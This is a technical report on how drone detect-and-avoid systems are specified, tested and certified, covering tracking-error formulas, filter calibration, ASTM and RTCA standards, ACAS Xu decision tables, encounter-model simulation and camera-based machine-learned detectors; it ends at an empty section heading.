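The drone meets the officers' limit at 20 nautical miles, where its predicted error is 582 and the limit is 727, but fails at 10, where the error is 443 and the limit is 363. As the threat approaches, the predicted error falls by about a quarter while the limit falls by half. A general score for the drone's awareness would hide the fact that the same sensors are good enough for one decision but not the other, so a safety case needs a separate limit for each decision.

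In the simulation, these sensors produced an error of 384 m at 10 nautical miles, which is within the officers' limit. The drone still fails at that distance because the formula overestimates the error and the threshold includes a margin.

### Problems with the formulas

The 25 check runs suggested that the formulas err on the side of caution. Of the 50 predictions, 13 were off by more than 10%, and all 13 were overestimates, the largest by 30%. No prediction was more than 9% too low. A drone using the formulas would sometimes reject a track that was good enough, which is safer than accepting a bad one if the drone has a safe fallback.

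The original 729 runs include worse cases. In one, the infrared sensor has direction errors of 7 degrees and a range error of 3 nautical miles, while the radar has direction errors of 3 degrees and a range error of 7 nautical miles. The formula predicts an error of 543 m at 20 nautical miles, so the drone passes easily, but Costello lists a simulated error of 893 m, well over the officers' limit. The formula wrongly passes at least five other runs at that distance, all with infrared direction errors of 7 degrees. None of the 25 random checks had such an uneven combination of errors.

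Taken literally, the negative weights mean that a less accurate radar range improves the drone's awareness. The most likely explanation is that the fused track relies less on the radar as its range error grows, which helps when the radar's directions are less accurate than the infrared sensor's. When the radar's direction errors were 7 degrees and the infrared sensor's were 5, raising the radar's range error from 3 to 7 nautical miles reduced the fused error from 952 m to 683 m. In another set of runs, where the infrared sensor had the less accurate directions, the same change increased the fused error from 475 m to 659 m. A formula that adds six separate contributions cannot represent both effects.

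The formulas also don't work for better sensors. With no sensor error, the track should match the true position exactly, but the formulas predict distances of −528 m and −442 m. They apply only to the range of errors that Costello and Xu simulated.

Chance may have influenced the weights too. At each point in the flight, all 729 runs used the same random draw, multiplied by each run's own standard deviation. A different sequence of draws might therefore give different weights. Costello and Xu recommend repeating the simulation with new draws.

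The encounter was also easy. The single intruder never turned or changed speed. The sensors covered every direction and never lost it, and the drone did not have to identify it as a threat. The experiment therefore measured tracking accuracy and left out detection, comprehension and most of projection.

Even for this decision, the distance between the track and the aircraft's true position is a rough measure, because the drone acts on range alone. At 20 nautical miles, a track that is 800 m off to the side changes the range by only about 9 m, while an error of 800 m along the line of sight makes the drone act about five seconds early or late. A sideways error can matter much more when two aircraft are about to pass each other, so the 800 m and 400 m limits should not be used for collision avoidance.

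The limits rest on opinion. A pilot gives a Cooper-Harper rating after flying the aircraft, but Costello and Xu did not test whether decisions get worse beyond 800 m. Their general method is still useful. An applicant can choose a decision, establish how much error it tolerates and find which sensors stay within that limit. But the applicant should determine this from many varied simulations and flights, not from these two formulas.

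A harder problem in service is that the formulas require the standard deviations of the drone's sensor errors. Engineers can measure these on a test range, but a dirty lens or a failing radar will change them just when the check is most needed.

### Estimating the error in flight

A drone can avoid fixed thresholds by using the uncertainty of the track. Suppose a fused track puts the threat 20.5 nautical miles away, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 5% chance that the threat is within 20 nautical miles. The drone could withdraw once this chance exceeds a set level. But if the true standard deviation is 0.6, the chance is about 20%, and the drone would act too late.

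The stated uncertainty therefore has to be right. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls this property calibration. If a filter is well calibrated, the true position lies inside its 90% ellipse in 90% of trials. A filter with a small average error can still have ellipses that are too small, so a less accurate filter can be better calibrated.

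Testers need the true positions to check this. In flight, a filter can only compare each new reading with its prediction. It divides the square of the gap between them by the square of the expected gap, so a gap of 200 m scores 4 if the expected gap was 100 m. For positions in two dimensions, the calculation combines both directions and the scores should average 2. A higher average suggests that the filter underestimates its errors.

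*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports a bias in this check. Filters usually discard readings with very high scores, which may come from noise or another aircraft, so the average covers only the accepted readings. With a cut-off that keeps 95% of valid readings, the average falls from 2 to 1.685 even if the filter is working perfectly. If two readings pass and the filter takes the one closer to its prediction, the average is 0.91.

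Some filters adjust themselves to bring the average back to 2. In Or's simulation of 1,200 trials, such a filter ended up estimating the variance of the sensor noise at 0.797 of its true value. It therefore allowed for smaller gaps and rejected more valid readings. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues describe how a pilot whose mental picture no longer matches reality keeps fitting new information into it until some event shows that the picture is wrong.

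Or's remedy is to compare the average with 1.685, which brought the noise estimate to 1.042 times the true value. A correct result on this check still does not prove that the track is right. When Or compared the corrected filter's tracks with the true positions and speeds, a similar score averaged 4.4 when it should have averaged 4.

Sometimes the readings leave part of an aircraft's position undetermined. Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, simulated a mobile phone network that tracks drones from the ground. With one transmitter and one receiver, the tracker could not determine the drone's height from the readings and had to assume one. Adding a second transmitter, or an antenna array that also measures elevation, removed the need to assume a height. Over five simulated flights, either change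 cut the spread of the final height estimates from 12.7 m to 0.2 m. But the array's estimates were still about 6 m off, despite their small spread.

Combining sensors can cause overconfidence too. If two tracks have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 100 m, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 71 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both sensors depend on the same faulty navigation unit, the true figure is 95 m. In tests for *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026), fusion that assumed independence gave more overconfident estimates as the correlation rose. Another method, covariance intersection, avoided severe overconfidence without requiring the correlation, but its uncertainty estimates were conservative, so an aircraft that uses it may turn away from traffic more often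 than necessary. Yan and colleagues, like many designers, neglect correlations between sensors because they do not know them.

Uncertainty settings that work in one kind of encounter may fail in another. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) reports that settings for a single drone did not transfer to three drones at different altitudes. The tracker calculated horizontal direction with a method valid only for targets nearly straight in front of the antenna. The single drone had stayed close to that position, so the test with it could not expose the mistake. Costello and Xu's test, with one head-on intruder, could miss the same kind of error.

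### Noticing that the picture is wrong

Disagreement between different sensors is one of the best warnings that an aircraft's awareness is wrong. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) compares it to sitting in a stationary train while the next train pulls out. Passengers see movement but feel no acceleration, so they look again. An aircraft can also check again when its camera and radar place an intruder in different positions, but it may get no such warning if both sensors fail for the same reason.

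Software can also check its measurements against an object's known shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests whether any position of the aircraft could produce the arrangement of runway points that a camera system has found, allowing for the stated uncertainty. If none could, at least one point must be wrong. The check reliably caught deliberately falsified predictions. However, it relies on stored runway dimensions, and the software has no such dimensions for an unknown aircraft.

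When a tracker rejects a reading, it needs another way to estimate the aircraft's position. The system in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) discards radar readings from beyond 800 m, where the radar's errors rise sharply. If any other reading fails its check, the system relies on its prediction of the aircraft's position until a valid reading arrives. This works for a short gap if the other aircraft flies straight. If a light aircraft at 120 knots starts turning at three degrees a second, a track that continues straight will be about 160 m off after 10 seconds and about 630 m after 20.

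These tracking checks can't help with an aircraft that no sensor has detected, because there is no track to check. According to *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), a detector may find nothing in a badly degraded image and still be highly confident that nothing is there. The proposed remedy measures how far the image differs from a clean one, independently of the detections. This method could distinguish clean images from degraded ones, including some affected by natural weather. An aircraft using it could treat a blurred image with no detections as a loss of awareness. The check would not warn of a glider that was too small to detect in a sharp image.

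Calibration scores can also hide missed aircraft. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026), which combines infrared and colour cameras, warns that a detector can look well calibrated because most of its test images contain a drone, so reporting one is usually correct. A detect-and-avoid system has the opposite imbalance, because most of its images show empty sky. If one image in a thousand contains an aircraft, a detector that always reports an empty sky with 99.9% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every aircraft. Testers therefore have to score a detector's confidence separately on the images that contain traffic.

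## What must a detect-and-avoid system demonstrate about other traffic?

A detect-and-avoid system has to make dangerous encounters much rarer than they would be if the unmanned aircraft held its course. For small drones, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) required the system to cut near mid-air collisions by at least 82% when the other aircraft broadcast its position, and by at least 70% when it did not. Applicants demonstrate this reduction mainly by simulating very large numbers of encounters, and they use flight tests to check that the simulations are realistic.

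### From first detection to return to course

The system has to complete six steps:

1. Detect the other aircraft. A sensor has to pick it out from background noise and from clutter such as cars, clouds and moving trees.
2. Track it. If the sensor loses the aircraft, the software may extend the track for a limited time.
3. Judge the threat. The software projects both paths and raises an alert if the drone must manoeuvre to stay well clear.
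4. Choose a manoeuvre, such as a turn, a climb or a descent.
5. Fly it early enough for it to work.
6. Return to course without creating a new conflict.

Errors in the early steps affect all the later ones, so ASTM requires the detecting software to report how uncertain each track is. For its most urgent alerts, the software must not use the other aircraft's flight plan, because the pilot could deviate from it at any time.

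Automatic return to course is less developed than the rest of collision avoidance, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as work still in progress. After an airliner avoids a collision, its pilots steer it back to their route. An aircraft without a pilot would need an automatic return, since turning back too soon could lead it into the aircraft it has just avoided.

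### What each sensor misses

| Source | What it provides | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder replies | Distance and altitude | Aircraft without a transponder. Direction is rough and altitude is rounded |
| Position broadcasts (ADS-B) | Accurate position and velocity | Aircraft that do not broadcast. A faulty broadcast gives a false position |
| Radar on the drone | Distance and closing speed, also in cloud and at night | Aircraft with weak echoes or outside its field of view. Cars can produce false tracks |
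| Cameras | Accurate direction | Aircraft in cloud or against the sun. Distance is hard to judge, and birds can look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Warning from any direction | Quiet aircraft. Wind and the drone's own noise drown out others |
| Sensors on the ground | Room for larger, more powerful equipment | Aircraft hidden by terrain. The drone may also lose its data link to the ground |

A glider without a transponder is hard to detect with almost any of these. It broadcasts nothing and has no engine to hear. It is also thin from the front, and a fibreglass airframe reflects radar poorly.

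Microphones are also limited by the speed of sound. Sound from an aircraft 3.3 nautical miles away takes about 18 seconds to arrive. In that time, an aircraft flying at 120 knots moves 0.6 nautical miles from the position the system detects.

A detect-and-avoid system may need to check the positions that other aircraft broadcast. According to Katz and colleagues, collision-avoidance equipment must confirm an ADS-B position by querying the other aircraft's transponder before using it. ASTM lets operators of small drones skip this check if they convince the regulator that this is acceptable for their operation.

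ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the FAA, keeps a separate track of each aircraft from each source and uses the best one. This avoids the overconfidence that comes from fusing sensors with related errors, but loses the extra accuracy that good fusion can provide.

Sensors for non-cooperative traffic are still being researched. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* that the FAA awarded $12 million to 19 drone projects in October 2026. The projects include ground-based equipment, an onboard system for large drones, and tests of passive radar, which picks up reflections of other transmitters' signals.

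### The standards in 2026

Standards from RTCA, a US organisation that develops them with regulators and manufacturers, cover larger drones that fly among ordinary traffic. ASTM's specification covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots, mostly below about 1,200 feet.

| Standard | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTCA DO-365 | Detect-and-avoid systems for larger drones | Edition C with Change 1, while edition D was due in December |
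| RTCA DO-386 | ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for larger drones | Original edition of December 2020 |
| RTCA DO-396 | ACAS sXu, the version for small drones | Published in 2022 |
| ASTM F3442 | Required performance of small drones' systems, whatever their design | Edition of 2025, with a revision under way |

After a standard is published, equipment built to it must still be approved for use on aircraft. The FAA signed an order in late February 2026 that sets out what equipment built to DO-365 or ACAS Xu must meet, according to an RTCA status report (2026). But in June, the FAA (2026) said it expected its guidance on approving ACAS Xu in aircraft in June 2028.

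The standards are also behind schedule. In October 2024, RTCA (2024) planned to revise ACAS Xu in the first half of 2026 to add functions for flying near airports. The FAA's June list still included only the original version. The committee had hoped to release edition D of DO-365 in March 2026, but RTCA (2026) moved the release to December.

### Well clear in feet and seconds

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. These distances reflect the size of crewed aircraft. Katz and colleagues estimate that less than one in ten of these events is an actual collision. A simulation that counts near mid-air collisions instead of actual ones can treat each aircraft as a point.

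Two small drones can pass much closer without touching, so DO-396 uses a smaller volume for them. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) adopts a matching measure for encounters between drones but does not yet set the required performance.

Well clear is a larger volume, and its size depends on the drone and the traffic:

| Encounter | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time limit |
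|---|---|---|---|
| Larger drone and cooperative aircraft, away from airports | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| Larger drone and non-cooperative aircraft | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Small drone and crewed aircraft | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |

The time limit is there because a fast aircraft is a hazard at a greater distance than a slow one. The simplest measure divides the distance r by the speed at which it is shrinking:

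τ = −r / ṙ

Here ṙ is the rate of change of the distance, which is negative when the aircraft are closing. This measure fails in a slow overtake. If a drone is 4,200 feet behind another aircraft and gaining on it at 10 knots, τ is 249 seconds, although a small turn by either aircraft could make the situation dangerous within seconds. DO-365 therefore uses a modified version:

τmod = −(r² − D²) / (r ṙ)

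D is 4,000 feet, and τmod is zero at any shorter distance. In the overtaking example, τmod is only 23 seconds. A larger drone is no longer well clear of a cooperative aircraft when three conditions all hold: τmod is 35 seconds or less, the two would pass within 4,000 feet horizontally if they held their courses, and their heights differ by less than 450 feet. Two aircraft meeting head-on at a closing speed of 200 knots reach this point when they are about 2.1 nautical miles apart.

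McDonough's slides on how the change would affect airborne radar, *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values*, explain that RTCA's committee chose the limits for non-cooperative traffic separately. With a smaller volume around the drone, the radar need not detect aircraft as far away, so more drones can carry a radar that meets the standard. However, a glider without a transponder is no safer to pass at close range than one with a transponder, and the smaller volume leaves less room for error with the traffic that is hardest to track.

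ASTM justifies its own smaller volume on the grounds that small drones close on other aircraft more slowly and that a near miss with one is less likely to be a collision. It has since introduced probabilistic definitions of loss of well clear and of the event it uses as a stand-in for a collision. One task in a July 2025 work item, ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), is to write guidance on complying with these definitions.

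### How far away must the system detect an aircraft?

Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to establish a track and 5 to judge the threat, a remote pilot takes 15 to approve the manoeuvre, and the drone needs another 30 to get out of the way. The chain takes 60 seconds. At a closing speed of 200 knots, the distance the two aircraft cover in that time is:

200 × 60 / 3,600 = 3.33 nautical miles

The sensor must detect the other aircraft at least that far away, more than three times the median distance at which Andrews's unalerted pilots saw an approaching Cessna. Each additional second adds 338 feet to the required distance. If the drone could act without waiting for approval, the chain would take 45 seconds and the required distance would fall to 2.5 nautical miles.

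At these distances, the drone gets out of the way only by the moment the aircraft would have met. It needs more distance to finish the 60-second chain before losing well clear. A small drone would need about 3.7 nautical miles, as would a larger drone meeting a non-cooperative aircraft. A larger drone meeting a cooperative aircraft would need about 5.5 nautical miles, but a position broadcast normally reaches much further. The calculation is cautious because the closing speed usually falls once the drone turns.

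ASTM leaves the detection range to the company that integrates the system. That company must work out the timing for its own drone and airspace, then show that the sensors detect aircraft at the resulting distance across their whole field of view.

### Counting near mid-air collisions

Suppose engineers simulate a million encounters. If the drone never manoeuvres, 10,000 of them end in a near mid-air collision. The engineers then rerun the same encounters with the system switched on, and 1,500 do. The risk ratio is:

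(1,500 / 1,000,000) / (10,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.15

This is a good result if the standard allows 0.18. But the same totals could look like this:

| Other aircraft | Near mid-air collisions without the system | With the system | Risk ratio | Highest ratio allowed by ASTM in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts ADS-B | 9,000 | 900 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Does not broadcast | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
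| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.15 | No combined limit |

The system does very well overall but prevents only 40% of near mid-air collisions with aircraft that do not broadcast. This is why ASTM sets separate limits. Its second category includes both aircraft with a transponder but no ADS-B and gliders with neither, so a system could achieve a ratio of 0.30 there and still perform poorly against the gliders.

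ASTM also capped the risk ratio for losing well clear at 0.40 for aircraft that broadcast and 0.50 for the rest. Without this second limit, a drone could meet the standard by swerving at the last moment every time. A system may still fail to prevent half of the losses of well clear with non-broadcasting aircraft, as long as it keeps enough of them from becoming near mid-air collisions.

In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it (a ratio of 0.125) and about 62 if both do (0.016). A drone that just meets the limit of 0.18 therefore reduces the risk less than TCAS on one aircraft, and much less than TCAS on both. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different encounters.

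ASTM's risk ratios account for normal sensor limits, delays and expected pilot performance, but not equipment failures. A separate requirement limited failures that stop the system working to fewer than one per 100 flight hours in the lowest-risk airspace it covers, and fewer than one per 1,000 in the next category. If each failure left the drone unprotected for an hour, a rate of one per 100 hours would raise a ratio of 0.18 only to about 0.19. False information can be worse than none because the drone may turn towards traffic, so ASTM set stricter limits of one per 1,000 and one per 10,000 hours for undetected faults that produce it.

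### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS follows a long set of rules. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity, checks whether a climb or a descent would give more separation, and recommends the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough. Changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that engineers compute beforehand.

The table gives the expected penalty for each possible manoeuvre in every situation. For turns, ACAS Xu defines a situation by the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically. A similar table covers climbs and descents. Larger drones often climb less well than airliners, so ACAS Xu advises gentler climbs and descents and compensates with turns.

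Engineers fill in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. A collision has a very high cost. Giving advice has a small one, as does reversing it, because otherwise the system would order manoeuvres all the time. The cost of an action a in a situation s is:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the action leads to the next situation, s′. The last term is the cost of the best action, a′, in that next situation. The probabilities allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft.

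In flight, the system does not know exactly which situation it is in. It represents the other aircraft's possible positions and speeds as a set of weighted samples, averages the costs over them and picks the cheapest action. Suppose another aircraft is at nearly the same height, and the track gives a 60% chance that it is slightly above and 40% that it is slightly below. Descending costs 5 if it is above and 90 if it is below, climbing costs the reverse, and waiting a second costs 30 either way. The averages are:

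- descend: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 90 = 39
- climb: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56
- wait: 30

The system waits, then descends if the next readings raise the chance that the other aircraft is above to 90%, because descending then has an average penalty of only 13.5. Katz and colleagues show the same behaviour in a simplified version of the table, which recommends waiting when two aircraft are flying level at almost the same height. Close to a collision, the table may also recommend no manoeuvre because none would help any more.

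The averaging accounts for uncertainty about aircraft the system has detected. But it treats that uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next step, so the system never turns just to get a better view. A pilot unsure about a distant speck might lift a wing or change heading to look again.

If both aircraft have compatible equipment, they coordinate, with the one that has the lower transponder address choosing first and sending the other a message such as "do not turn left". Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, for instance both to the right, but in opposite directions when one overtakes the other. A glider without such equipment cannot receive the message, and its pilot may turn into the drone's path.

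When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X calculates the worst outcome of each manoeuvre for any of them and picks the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad. If one aircraft is on each side at the same distance, turning either way could be equally bad, and the system may hold its course.

### What DAIDALUS proves

NASA's DAIDALUS, which DO-365 includes as a reference design, leaves more of the choice to the pilot. It calculates which headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would lead to a loss of well clear within a set time. The pilot sees these as coloured bands on a display and picks a heading outside them. If the drone can no longer avoid losing well clear, DAIDALUS shows which manoeuvres would restore it.

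NASA used PVS, the theorem prover that Costello and Xu used for landing sites, to prove that DAIDALUS's main calculations are correct. If DAIDALUS marks a heading as free of conflict, an aircraft that flies it as modelled will stay well clear for the time considered. NASA also proved that two aircraft with the same data will agree on whether they are well clear. It tested the program code against the proven mathematics because computers round numbers and the proofs use exact ones.

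Like the Liverpool model checks, the proof relies on the sensors, and it assumes that the other aircraft holds its velocity. It rules out errors in the geometry, but DAIDALUS can still show a heading as free when it leads to an undetected glider.

### Can the aircraft act without a pilot's consent?

ASTM's specification allows a detect-and-avoid system to be fully manual, with the pilot deciding on and flying every manoeuvre, or fully automated, with the system doing both. But ASTM assumes that the pilot in command stays informed, and it expects some human interaction or oversight even for highly autonomous systems. Meeting the specification therefore shows that a drone can avoid traffic without the pilot's prior approval, but not that it can fly without supervision.

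DO-365 relies more on the pilot for staying well clear. According to a description of ACAS Xu on GlobalSpec, a library of engineering standards, a remote pilot flying under instrument rules coordinates with air traffic control after a well-clear alert. A pilot who is not in contact with a controller may decide whether to manoeuvre. Collision avoidance is the last resort, and for this the ACAS Xu design also allows the autopilot to carry out the system's advice.

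This division makes sense when a pilot is available, because a well-clear alert leaves the pilot time to consider right of way and talk to a controller, while a collision-avoidance alert may not. Without a pilot, the software would also have to decide how to respond to the well-clear alert, which involves more judgement.

### Encounter models and flight tests

Engineers estimate a risk ratio with an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are close together. They can't measure the ratio in flight because that would take thousands of near mid-air collisions. The models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

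Katz and colleagues explain how analysts build a statistical model of encounters from radar data. The analysts find encounters in the data and record quantities such as altitude, speed and turn rate. They then fit a network of probabilities that preserves the links between these quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. A second network describes how the quantities change from one moment to the next. A computer can draw a starting situation from the first network and use the second to continue it, producing as many new encounters as the engineers need.

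Some models describe aircraft under air traffic control, whose paths are related because a controller keeps them apart. Others describe aircraft flying visually and independently. There are separate models for gliders, balloons and airships, and for small drones.

The engineers have to simulate many encounters because near mid-air collisions are rare. In the example above, a count of 1,500 collisions of this kind determines the result to within about 5%. With a thousand encounters instead of a million, they would expect only one or two with the system switched on, which is far too few to calculate a ratio. They can save time by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then giving them less weight in the result.

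Under ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), applicants first use flight tests to check their models of sensors and other components against the real equipment, and then calculate the risk ratios from many simulations. The flight tests would catch a problem like NASA's in Alaska, where the radar fell short of its specified range.

The developers of the airliner version, ACAS Xa, flew 279 scripted encounters and found several problems. They then flew it across the United States for nine months of normal operations, and made further changes to its alerts and tracking software as a result. Such flights reveal faults and help check the simulation's accuracy, but scripted encounters always keep the aircraft a safe distance apart, so they cannot measure how often the system would fail in a dangerous encounter.

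Recent testing has concentrated on ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, whether crewed or uncrewed. RTCA's *Summary of Plenary #46* (August 2025) recorded that human-in-the-loop simulations were complete, and that those set near airports had raised questions for two standards committees. Sagetech, an equipment manufacturer, reports three successful flight-test events with planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport, although its test reports describe some anomalies.

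The better evidence on risk reduction is for crewed aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS across several large sets of simulated encounters. This wide range shows how much a result can depend on the encounters used.

### What a good risk ratio can hide

Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when the other aircraft flies straight and 0.60 when it turns. If turning aircraft account for a tenth of the near mid-air collisions in the encounter model, the overall ratio is 0.105, and the system passes a limit of 0.18. If they account for three tenths, the same system has a ratio of 0.215 and fails.

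Choosing the right encounters is difficult in practice. At the August 2025 meeting, RTCA's committee heard that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had found a fault in its model of traffic near airports. Much of the model's data came from operations outside the standard's assumed scope. The laboratory could remove airports with parallel runways less than 4,300 feet apart, and asked the committee whether that was acceptable. Further changes would need more money.

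A model can also be suitable for only some purposes. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing whether a drone stays well clear. For example, a simulated encounter that begins when the aircraft are already close is of little use for judging whether the drone would have acted early enough.

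Non-cooperative aircraft are the hardest to detect and to model. A transponder gives a radar station the aircraft's altitude and often its identity, but a plain radar echo gives neither. Where data are scarce, model builders have to rely on expert opinion, so the risk ratio is least certain for non-cooperative aircraft.

Designers may also tune a system to its test. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between simulated evaluations and adjustments to the logic. This is sensible, but a final result is more convincing if it comes from encounters the designers did not use for tuning. According to RTCA, it and its European counterpart planned guidance for December 2026 on which measures and encounter sets to use, partly as a checklist for regulators.

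Engineers can search for failures directly with adaptive stress testing. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to look for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near mid-air collision. Reviewers can then examine the specific failures it finds, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

An average also combines near mid-air collisions that the system fails to prevent with those it causes. Of the 1,500 in the example, perhaps 1,300 would have happened anyway, while in the other 200 the aircraft would have passed safely if the drone had done nothing. The ratio is still 0.15. The 200 deserve separate attention in a decision to remove the pilot, because the drone's own action created the danger. Some would come from false alarms, which ASTM includes in the ratio if they lead to a hazardous manoeuvre. ASTM suggests keeping false alarms below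 10% of all tracks, but describes the figure as engineering judgement.

Finally, a system can meet its standard and still not prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as intended in the 2025 accident near Washington. It does not recommend manoeuvres below about 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300. Drone standards have similar limits. According to RTCA's summary, Edition B of DO-365 covered approaches and departures but excluded the visual traffic pattern, the circuit that light aircraft fly around an airfield. General aviation in the United States, which includes light aircraft, has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the worldwide rate for large jets. Katz and colleagues name heavy traffic near airports as one of the reasons.

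## Can a detector built by machine learning be certified?

In early December 2026, the main international standard for machine-learned aviation software was still a draft. Its first edition will not cover the software whose failure would be most serious, and regulators have started with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. Camera detectors can track most aircraft within about 700 metres, but they do much worse when the other aircraft appears against the ground. Enough testing might justify using such a detector on a small drone, but regulators and industry have not agreed what evidence would be sufficient for a larger aircraft with no pilot.

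### Why developers use cameras

A camera can detect a glider that has no transponder, as long as the glider is visible. Cameras are also light and cheap, and many small drones cannot carry a radar. The software is the difficult part. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) shows an aircraft less than 15 pixels wide in an image 2,448 pixels across. Rules that tell such a small shape from a bird or a treetop are hard to write, so developers train a neural network instead. A network is a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the output matches the aircraft that people have marked in a large set of images.

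A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery business, allow for this. The other aircraft's possible positions lie along the line of sight, and so close to the plane containing both aircraft's directions of flight. The drone therefore steers at right angles to that plane. In simulated encounters, this worked substantially better than steering directly away from the point where the software predicted the other aircraft would pass.

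The method works even with a poor distance estimate, but the drone still has to detect the other aircraft in time. Callari and colleagues write that a small drone can reliably detect and track aircraft only at less than a kilometre if those aircraft may not be broadcasting their position. At a closing speed of 200 knots, that leaves less than ten seconds before the two could collide.

### What the detectors achieve

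Much of the published work uses a dataset that Amazon helped to release in 2021. It contains about 5,000 two-minute flight sequences, with more than 3.3 million labelled images. Ghosh and colleagues trained their detector, AirTrack, on it. AirTrack lines up successive images to cancel the camera's movement, searches the whole picture, and then searches the most promising areas again. Another network then rejects false alarms.

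AirTrack tracked at least 95% of aircraft within 700 metres. Over all distances, it found only 46% of the aircraft in individual images, but many of the aircraft were far away. A more useful figure is that in 96.4% of encounters, it tracked the aircraft for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (610 metres).

False alarms occurred in 1.8 of every 1,000 images. At ten images a second, that is about 65 an hour, although several may come from the same object. Without the network that rejects false alarms, there would have been about 400 an hour. That network also rejected a few real aircraft.

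Whether 700 metres is enough depends on the drone. According to the 2020 edition of ASTM's standard, a drone flying at 90 knots and turning at 21 degrees a second needs a range of 666 metres. One flying at 30 knots needs 1,222 metres, even if it turns three times as fast. Andrews's unalerted pilots often saw a Cessna from much further away, at a median of about 1.8 km, but missed it completely in 44% of encounters. The detector seems more consistent at short range, though the tests were too different for a close comparison.

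The background makes a large difference. *Demonstrating ViSafe* describes a drone that used AirTrack to avoid other drones in 12,000 simulated flights and a few real flights.

| Measure | Other aircraft against the sky | Other aircraft against the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft found in individual images (AirTrack) | 59% | 36% |
| False alarms per 1,000 images (AirTrack) | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Risk ratio in simulation (ViSafe) | 0.10 | 0.91 |
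| Real flights that came too close (ViSafe) | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

When the other aircraft appeared against the ground, the system prevented only 9% of the simulated near-collisions. A delivery drone flies low, so crewed traffic usually appears above it against the sky, which helps, but a hill behind a low-flying helicopter also creates clutter.

The evidence on haze is more limited. Visibility was good in 69% of the sequences in Amazon's dataset and poor in only 5%. In the ViSafe simulations, some weather conditions caused detection and tracking failures and raised the risk ratio.

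Unfamiliar aircraft are another problem. ViSafe's developers estimated their detection range by scaling from tests with a helicopter, which gave 163 times the other aircraft's width, measured diagonally from the front. For a glider with 15-metre wings, this rule gives 2.4 km. At that distance each pixel covers about a metre, far more than the thickness of a glider's wing. *TransVisDrone* (2022) lists helicopters, aeroplanes and drones in the dataset, along with birds and balloons that happened to appear, but does not mention gliders. Researchers are still collecting data to fill such gaps. For example, *A2A-UAV* (2026) presents images of drones taken from other drones, because many earlier collections came from sensors on the ground.

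### Why ten images are not ten chances

Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses an aircraft in 10% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing an aircraft for a whole second would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion.

Now suppose that 9% of aircraft fly in front of a dark hillside, where the detector always misses them, and that it misses the others in only 1% of images. It still misses aircraft in about 10% of images overall. But the chance of missing an aircraft for a whole second is now 9%, and a faster camera would not reduce it.

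A detector that misses an aircraft in one image is likely to miss it in the next, because the hillside behind it, the haze and the aircraft's shape hardly change. Testers should therefore count encounters rather than images, which means Amazon's 3.3 million images amount to at most a few thousand independent tests.

### Software without a trace

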